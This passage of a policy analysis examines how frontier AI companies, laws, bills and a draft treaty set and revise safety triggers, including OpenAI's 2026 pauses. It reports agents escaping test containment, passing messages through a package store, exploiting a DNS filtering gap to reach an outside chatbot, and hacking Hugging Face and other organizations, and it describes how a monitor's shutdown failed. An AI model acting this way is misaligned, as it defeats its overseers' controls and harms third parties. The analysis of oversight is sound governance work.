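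Critics complain that Anthropic let people believe it had made a stronger promise than it had. It had described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and many people took this to be binding. GovAI agrees that Anthropic failed to correct the impression. Whether the company broke its word depends on how much weight one gives a footnote. It never invoked the exception, and it changed the policy openly before any model had triggered a pause. But this is close to what Kydland and Prescott predicted. The commitment that seemed best in 2023 came to seem too burdensome as the time to honour it approached, and nobody outside the company could hold it to the earlier plan.

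GovAI's two researchers disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They prefer Anthropic's choice to drop the commitment and explain why over two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which it believed would do harm, or kept it and relied on the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that each new model added little risk. The researchers already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they think the change did less damage than it seems to have done. They also value the Risk Reports, because no other frontier company explains in a structured way why it goes ahead.

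GovAI has several reservations. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and a report that finds unacceptable risk and then justifies deployment won't have the same effect. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Independent review is required only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could automate the work of top research teams. The three options also leave out some promises Anthropic could easily have made whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain level. GovAI also argues that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic's first roadmap included a plan to propose a "regulatory ladder" of policies that become stricter as risk increases.

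### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, sets two thresholds for each kind of dangerous capability. If a model reaches "High", the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before the company deploys it. If a model reaches "Critical", the framework also requires such safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

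The capability thresholds are fairly specific, but "sufficiently minimize" leaves a lot to judgement. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. This resembles guided discretion, except that the decision-makers work for the company they regulate.

In April 2025 OpenAI added its own exception, which allows it to reduce its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, then announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The same revision removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers. Fortune (2025) quotes one critic who accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but was glad that it had updated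 the framework at all.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra protection. In the February 2025 version, the company warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That condition is broader than OpenAI's, which applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system.

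All three companies have therefore made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. If each company adopts a costly safeguard only when the others have it, the industry can settle with all of them using it or none of them using it, and in either case no single company has a reason to change. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards helps only after another company has adopted them.

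METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that company frameworks commonly include conditions for halting development and plans to update the frameworks over time. Companies can therefore revise the conditions under which they promised to halt development.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's framework faced its hardest test in July 2026. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The agents used an internal store of software packages to leave one another messages and to get online. Mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, about the size of its GPT-5.6 Sol.

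OpenAI had rated Sol's cyber skills High. If the research model was about as skilled, it was below Critical, the level at which the framework requires extra safeguards during development. The High threshold's ban on unsafe deployment did not apply either, since nobody was deploying the model.

Over the next ten weeks OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | Did a written trigger apply? |
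|---|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet | The Hugging Face break-in | None cited |
| From late July, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | The break-in and wider security worries | None cited |
| 7 August | Work on its model Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Tests that could not rule out Critical cyber skills | Yes, the Critical threshold |
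| 20 September | One training run | An agent that reached an outside chatbot | Yes, but staff stopped the run late |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | The same escape | None cited |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' security concerns | An unspecified "bar" |

The restrictions of 7 August have the clearest basis in a written trigger. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced them the day after the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company considered itself bound by the framework to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI acted before it was certain, as Anthropic had done with ASL-3. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)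 reports that by 1 September the company had enough evidence to designate Astra as its first Critical model.

The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was probably a management decision. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) dates its start to late July, before the finding about Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which disclosed the pause on 18 August, says the company wanted time to meet its own standards and cites no clause that required it to stop. It also calls for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

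The August announcement did introduce a new trigger. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a good design because the teams are expected to pause even if they are still unsure whether a breach occurred. Monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computation as the activity it watches, so OpenAI was also spending a good deal on the data behind the trigger.

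A month later the system detected an escape but did not stop it in time. On 20 September an agent working on a search task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The trigger and its threshold had worked, but the automatic shutdown they were supposed to set off failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

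OpenAI responded by halting all training and evaluation of its most capable models, which went far beyond the 30-minute rule, which concerns only the flagged activity. Again it cited no clause requiring this. It did announce a de-escalation rule, under which work would resume once the company had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had carried out further attacks on its own system. Writing this rule during the pause was better than having none, but OpenAI wanted to resume and also set the conditions for doing so. In late October, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training was running again, without internet access.

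During the pause, OpenAI also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour.

These decisions support discretion, because managers stopped more work than their written rules required, in response to a danger the rules had largely missed. But each of the two training pauses lasted two weeks or less and followed an actual escape. The pause Anthropic was contemplating would have been much harder for a company to accept, since it might have lasted years and would have been based on ambiguous test results. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that a company would stop for long, or before anything had gone wrong.

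OpenAI has since turned some of its improvised measures into rules. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. If a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically. A central control room can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own program has no stop function. If the control room fails, frontier research models stop too.

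Like the 90-day deadline for failing banks, that last rule leads to the safer outcome if there is a breakdown. It also directly addresses the fault of 20 September. A halt to all frontier training is still largely a matter of judgement. OpenAI promises to stop training or hold back a release if the evidence of safety falls below its standard, but the company itself decides whether that has happened.

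### What the frameworks leave out

Company thresholds mostly cover one developer's own models and one kind of hazard at a time. The events of 2026 did not fit these limits. The break-in at Hugging Face combined strong cyber skills with misaligned behaviour, and the victim was another AI company. In August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios. By late September, Anthropic had admitted that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations, according to TechSpot. Two leading developers had similar failures within months of each other, but a threshold that measures one company's model cannot detect a pattern across the industry.

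A company could write a trigger for this, such as a duty to recheck its own test environments within a week of a confirmed escape at any other developer. The company would need the other developer to share the details quickly, and both might hesitate to share them with a competitor. The conditions companies have written about rivals concern the strength of the rivals' safeguards, and most of them make it easier for a company to do less.

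Separate thresholds can also miss dangerous combinations. A model that scores just below the thresholds for both cyber skills and sabotage triggers neither, even though it may be more dangerous than a model that is excellent at breaking into systems but not inclined to undermine its operators. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess overall risk, could catch such a case, but they do not automatically trigger stronger measures.

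### Why the rules loosened

The timing of Anthropic's revisions suggests that companies tend to loosen their own triggers as they get close to reaching them. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the month it first had to meet it, and dropped the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after admitting that it could hardly rule out having reached it. A more charitable explanation is that companies learn most about a rule when they are about to apply it. A threshold that seemed reasonable in 2023 may turn out to be impossible to measure, and a sensible company would then change it.

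These few cases are consistent with the view that companies revised their commitments because of the burden they imposed, as well as what the companies had learned. If learning were the only reason, one would expect companies to add burdensome commitments as well as weaken them. Anthropic added duties in 2026, including regular reports, more power for the trust and a new category for sabotage. These are far less burdensome than a pause or protection against state-backed thieves, which are no longer firm commitments. OpenAI accepted burdensome new controls, but only after its agents had attacked other people's systems.

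This is the reverse of mandate expansion, where an agency that controls its own trigger may be tempted to lower the threshold to gain more power. A company in that position is tempted to raise the threshold or weaken the measure to save money and time. Both have good technical reasons to want flexibility, and outsiders find it hard to tell those reasons from self-interest.

Anthropic and OpenAI now also keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic has a similar compliance framework. Neither company can end those obligations by revising its document.

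## What triggers do AI laws, bills and draft treaties contain?

A company can change its own safety policy whenever its leaders choose, but to change a trigger in a law, it has to persuade the legislature or an official the legislature has authorized to change it. Laws and proposals for frontier AI differ in who that official is, and even more in what their triggers set off. In California, training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP creates duties to publish and report, while one draft treaty would ban training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

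| Text | Trigger | What it sets off | Who decides | Who may change the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | The Commission | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects |
| SB 53, California (law) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety documents and incident reports | The developer applies it and the attorney general enforces it | The legislature, with yearly advice |
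| RAISE Act, New York (law, from January 2027) | Almost the same as California's | Similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for incidents | A new state office and the attorney general | The legislature |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An evaluation suggests that a model is dangerous | The government may block it | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Congress; the regulator designs the evaluations |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | A developer wants to release an advanced model | The developer needs approval first | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Congress; the regulator designs the evaluations |
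| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | A model is about to go into use, inside or outside the company | Government tests, and a block if the model is too dangerous | The Commerce Secretary | Congress; the government sets the safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A court may block the model | A federal court | Congress alone |
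| Draft treaty on superintelligence | More than 10²² FLOP; more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring; a ban | Authorities of the member states | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China |

### Europe's presumption

The EU AI Act of 2024 reserves its heaviest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP qualifies. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks after a model qualifies or the developer learns that it will.

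When notifying the Commission, the developer may argue that its model is an exception whose particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The developer has to substantiate this argument, and the Commission accepts or rejects it. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP but uses inefficient methods, so the model performs well below the leading ones. Poor test results would then be good evidence for the company, because the legal definition compares its model with the most advanced ones.

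Under that comparison, a model can lose what the Act calls "high-impact capabilities" without any change in its abilities, because other developers have built better models. This makes sense if the law is mainly meant to address new dangers that nobody yet understands, but less sense for a fixed danger. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen can still do so after better models appear. The compute threshold partly corrects for this by keeping older large models in the class unless their developers successfully object.

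The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, the quality of its training data, its test results and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider. This second route makes the law less dependent on compute, but it gives the Commission more discretion and takes into account a model's popularity as well as its dangerous capabilities.

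A developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It doesn't need permission to release the model. If an evaluation later raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can demand further safeguards, and it can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines run up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer's duties apply almost automatically, but the Commission uses its judgement in deciding whether to restrict or withdraw a model. American law on failing banks, by contrast, gives regulators the least discretion at the final step.

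The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the reporting duty triggered by an incident depends on a single definition and that its scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and has not disclosed whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, and favours interpreting the duty according to its purpose. A broader reading would give the Commission earlier warnings, but it would also widen the duty without a vote, so an amendment would be better if legislators could agree on one in time.

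### Who can move the European threshold?

The European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it adopts under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit. This puts it in much the same position as the director of the AI Safety Office who lowered a reporting threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

The power comes with several checks. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. Parliament or the Council can then block the delegated act by objecting within three months, which either can extend to six, and either can revoke the power at any time. Under the Act, the purpose of a change is to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, for example as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient.

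If the Commission lowered the line mainly to gain influence over tutoring software, it would be acting outside that purpose, and companies could challenge it in court, though its motive would be as hard to prove as the director's. The political veto is probably the stronger protection, because Parliament and the Council can object to a change without proving a bad motive.

The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. Under a sunset clause, the power would instead end if legislators did nothing. The Act also requires a general review by August 2029 and every four years after that. If capability doubled every six months, it would grow 256-fold between reviews, so the threshold can keep up only if the Commission amends it by delegated act in the meantime.

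### California and New York

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer must publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* gives the deadline for reporting an incident as 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public.

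Under a second threshold, a developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. This spares small firms some work, but revenue is a poor guide to what a firm can build. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no revenue could train one of the world's strongest models without having to publish a framework.

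The Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, would have exempted that start-up completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it counted only companies with revenues above $50 million as frontier developers. But its definition of a critical safety incident was broader than the state laws', because it included events that had caused no actual harm. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, differences over definitions and scope can seem small but have often been serious obstacles to legislation.

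SB 53 contains no trigger for stopping a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is little to a company with billions in revenue. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of up to €600 million. Most 2026 Claude models also fall below SB 53's compute threshold. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained a single model above the threshold, but it would not have to report on the models below it.

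By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" in the state's frontier AI law. No official can change these definitions without a new law. This protects developers from a director who might change them to serve her own ambitions, and it lets voters see who made the decision. But if legislators ignore advice to update the definitions, the old thresholds stay and the law covers less and less of the danger it was written for.

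New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the rest close to SB 53. The Act still differs from SB 53 mainly in its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, its penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and its creation of an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

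New York therefore gave up the only trigger in either its law or California's that could have kept a model off the market. But it created an office with its own staff, which California does not have. An office that works only on frontier AI will notice gaps in the law sooner than a department that reports once a year, and will have a reason to ask for more power.

### Three bills in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, none close to becoming law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

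Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Their bill (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines catastrophic risk with the same figures for deaths, injuries and property damage as SB 53, and requires the risk to be foreseeable and material. Trahan's revised version drops the July bill's override of state laws such as SB 53, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revised version relies on independent organisations to evaluate models and has no binding federal safety standards, so Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three.

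Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent evaluators, but it would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. A developer's wish to release a model triggers this requirement, whether or not anyone has found evidence of danger. Hashim and colleagues compare this to a licensing regime and think it would formalize what the Trump administration already does.

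The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders.

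The difference between these designs matters most when evidence is ambiguous, as with the model whose ratio of 2.3 came from a test too small to show that the true ratio was above two. Under a licensing law, the developer must satisfy the regulator before releasing the model. Under a law that lets the government block dangerous models, officials must make the case for blocking it, and the model may be in use while they prepare that case. A shortage of staff at the regulator delays harmless models under a licensing law and lets some dangerous ones through under a power to block.

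### Limits on growth

The SAFE draft is also the first of these bills to regulate the pace of progress. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could also require a given level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

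Unlike a capability threshold, a bound on growth limits how fast models improve. By scores Kaplan published, OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and o3, released 11 months later. Under a bound of 15 points a year, the same gain would have taken almost 18 months. The bound would have slowed OpenAI even if both models were harmless, and it would eventually let a company reach a very dangerous level if it got there slowly enough. It is meant to give people time to build safeguards, so it is best suited to cases where nobody knows exactly which level of capability is dangerous.

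CAISI would have to settle many details, including whether a company could save up unused growth. If it could, it could release nothing for two years and then a model 30 points stronger, leaving society no time to adjust to the steps in between. If it couldn't, it would have a reason to release something every year to avoid losing its allowance. A limit on inputs such as training compute would be easier to check, but it would miss gains from better methods.

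The draft would let CAISI decide how much growth to allow, which gives the regulator a great deal of power. CAISI could set the bound at 15 points a year or at one point a year, and a one-point bound would come close to a pause. Legislators who want to keep the decision to pause for themselves could set a minimum rate in the law or require a vote for any bound below it.

### Emergency powers first, duties later

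Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE draft's biggest problem is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If capability doubled every six months, models would be eight times as capable by then. Companies need time to comply, and CAISI would need time to hire evaluators and write standards, but if the law passed in January 2027, most of its duties would not start until July 2028.

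The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency power to halt models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a targeted power for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It would reduce the most serious risk of waiting for the standards, because the government could halt such a model even in the first month.

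A staged response usually ends with a halt, but for its first 18 months the SAFE AI Act would let the Secretary order one without most of the earlier steps that produce evidence for it. The Secretary might then hesitate for lack of proof, or act on little more than suspicion. Bringing forward a few light duties, such as incident reports and access for testers, would reduce both dangers.

### Anthropic's draft

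In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could stop a company from releasing or using a model only when there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that more than 50 people would die or suffer serious injuries, or that damage would exceed $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

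Anthropic's draft takes these figures from California's SB 53, where they help to determine what developers must assess and report, but uses them to determine whether the government can stop a model. It also requires the risk to be "imminent", which is a stricter condition than in the July text of FRONTIER, which requires the risk to be "material". If evaluators estimated a 3 per cent chance that someone would use a model to kill more than 50 people over the next two years, most people would call that risk material, but few judges would call it imminent.

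The list of sources is also narrower than California's, which includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy requires protection against chemical weapons. But the government would have no ground under the company's bill for blocking a model that could help people make chemical weapons if it posed none of the three listed risks.

Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk on the list would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

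The Commerce Department could not then halt the model on its own authority. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluators' findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public.

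Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. A judge who had already found an imminent risk of mass death would presumably give that harm some weight anyway, but the omission could matter in a close case, especially if the developer had exact figures for its losses and the government had only a rough estimate of the danger.

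Critics also expect the evaluators to be weak. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. FRONTIER, by contrast, sets standards for evaluators.

The most general complaint is that Anthropic's draft bill is too rigid. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI and keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* (Tom's Hardware) points out that the Commerce Department would effectively become the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim concludes that the bill might make stopping a dangerous model harder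 than it is now.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill represents proposals the company had been advocating to federal and state lawmakers since June, and called them sensible policies that Congress should act on. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will revise that wording. Cimino also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. His reply addresses state laws more directly than the imminence test or the role of the court.

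The court has a better justification than the one Anthropic has given in public. Hashim reads the bill as the work of a company targeted by a capricious executive branch, and the government had used export controls against Anthropic's models in 2026. An official who can halt a model on her own judgement can also threaten a halt to win an unrelated dispute. Whichever company she dislikes, a judge who does not have to defer to her makes that harder, and a fixed list of dangers keeps the power from spreading to tutoring software.

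But they don't require such a slow procedure. A law could let an emergency order take effect at once and lapse unless a court confirms it within two weeks. Protection against a hostile official doesn't require a ban on stricter state laws either. Rigid federal triggers would be easier to defend if California and New York could still make up for their faults, and Hashim's complaint is strongest where the draft combines rigid triggers with that ban. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research, some of which improve on FRONTIER.

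### A treaty that bans large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes much lower thresholds. The institute regards superintelligence built with anything like current methods as a threat to human survival. The agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the "Strict Threshold", and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither, and people could keep using existing models.

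These limits would have stopped models that were already behind the frontier in 2025. By the paper's estimates, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both figures are above the proposed ban's threshold and below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Scher and colleagues chose low numbers because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because they think setting a threshold too high would do far more damage than setting it too low.

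The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Each would want to check the other's compliance, so member states would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

The chip limit is meant to make the training limits enforceable, but it works better for the upper threshold than for the lower one. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second during training, a hidden cluster of 16 would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP.

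The thresholds can change during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in modifying the agreement, so that it can respond quickly, and they give the governing role to the Executive Council. The council could lower a threshold much faster than if every member had to ratify the change. Two governments could also tighten limits on companies in countries with no seat on the council, though the council could admit other powerful states. If each founding member had a veto, either could block a reduction that the other thought urgent.

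The council would probably have to lower the thresholds repeatedly. If better methods reduced the compute needed for a given capability by two thirds every year, the ban's threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in four years to hold capability constant. It would then be almost as low as the monitoring threshold, and 16 hidden chips could complete an illegal training run in nine days.

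For this reason the agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues want these restrictions to be as narrow as possible, but expect that the coalition may have to extend them to other approaches to AI that seem likely to lead to superintelligence. Limiting research would slow the decline of the compute thresholds, but it would also give governments authority over what scientists may study. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would forgo useful AI and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they consider both preferable to a race.

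The agreement would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They set numerical thresholds for when the ban begins, but no comparable threshold for when the council should lift it.

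## Why do mandates expand?

The reasons mandates expand partly determine how far the coalition in the draft superintelligence treaty would stretch its powers over research. Scholars have drawn at least six explanations, mostly from evidence on government departments and international organisations that have little to do with AI. Some explanations concern what officials want and others concern the events and tools that let them get it, so several can be true of the same body.

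### What officials want

The economist William Niskanen gave the best-known answer in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). Officials gain pay, prestige and security from larger budgets, so they try to get them. They often succeed because the legislature that funds them knows roughly what their work is worth but not how little it could cost.

Suppose an agency's *Q* inspections a year are worth 100*Q* − *Q*² thousand dollars to the public, and each inspection costs $20,000. The public gains most from 40 inspections, which bring $2.4 million of benefit for $800,000. But if the agency can offer legislators a single take-it-or-leave-it budget, they will accept anything up to 80 inspections, where benefit and cost are both $1.6 million. An agency that asks for the most they will accept does twice as many inspections as it should and leaves the public no better off than if the agency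 didn't exist.

Niskanen's model concerns how much of a single service an agency supplies. It can explain why mandates expand only if we also assume that agencies can get bigger budgets by taking on new tasks. Some evidence supports this assumption. The political scientist Julia Gray found that many international economic organisations had widened their scope, often to try to attract outside financing.

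In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore call the budget theory "rather battered". Many officials at NATO and at the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, for example, opposed the expansion of their own organisations. Barnett and Finnemore accept that officials care about money and turf, but argue that the norms of their profession often matter more. These norms can expand a mandate even if nobody wants a larger budget. The United Nations and the European Union trained police in non-Western countries because they believed that Western policing would help democracy. But professional police need courts and prisons, courts need lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law, so the police training grew into a package of legal reforms.

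*State Formation, Liberal Reform, and the Growth of International Organizations* (Sinclair, 2015) describes the same kind of conviction on a larger scale. People saw the growth of international organisations over the past century as necessary for making modern states on a broadly Western model, and the organisations' legal powers expanded by both formal and informal means.

### One task needs another

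The police example also works without a belief in democracy, because an arrest achieves little if no court can try the suspect. The political scientist Ernst Haas built a theory on this kind of dependence in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) and called the process "spillover". In 1951, six European countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. But a common market in steel works badly if each country sets its own rules for the railways that carry the ore, so governments come under pressure to integrate transport as well.

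Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, explain that Haas described other causes of expansion besides technical pressure. He expected companies and trade unions to move their lobbying to the European level, find that they benefited and ask for more. He also expected officials of the common authority to broker deals in which each government gave up something in one field and gained something in another.

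Haas at first believed that spillover would be automatic, and he predicted a European political community within about a dozen years. In 1965–66 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, effectively paralysed the Community's institutions, and by the mid-1970s Haas had declared the theory obsolete. The theory regained support when integration picked up again in the mid-1980s. The technical pressures had existed throughout, so they can't by themselves explain why integration stalled and resumed when it did. A determined government can refuse further integration or accept a common market that works badly.

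### Crises, tools and elastic words

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew in jumps during wars and depressions. When each emergency ended, the government gave up some of its new powers but not all of them. This is a ratchet effect, named after a mechanism that turns easily in only one direction. If an agency with ten powers gains six in each crisis and loses four afterward, it has twelve after one crisis and sixteen after three.

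Governments can also find new uses for powers that remain in law. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the war against Germany, and in March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt relied on it to close every bank in the country during a financial panic. Measuring a crisis's lasting effect on a mandate requires comparing the mandate afterwards with what the earlier trend would have produced, rather than with its size before the crisis, because an agency that was already gaining a power every year would have grown anyway.

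Databases and software can have a similar effect, because a second use costs much less than the first. Koops relates function creep to both ratchets and spillovers. Techdirt's *Classic Function Creep As EU Police May Gain Access To Asylum Seekers* gives the example of Cleanfeed, a filter that the British telecoms company BT installed to block child abuse images. In 2011 a court ordered BT to block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The order was practical because the filter already existed.

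A legislature can also approve the reuse of data. Eurodac is a European database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, set up to help decide which country should handle a claim. While the European Parliament considered letting police search it, Privacy International's *The EURODAC debate* accused the authorities of breaking the promises they made when collecting the data. Legislators approved police access in 2013. By the definitions used here this was an amendment, not mandate drift, but the asylum seekers had already given their fingerprints and had no vote.

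The AI Now Institute has published the more radical view that function creep is how algorithmic systems normally operate. If so, the systems that have kept to their original purpose are the ones that need explaining.

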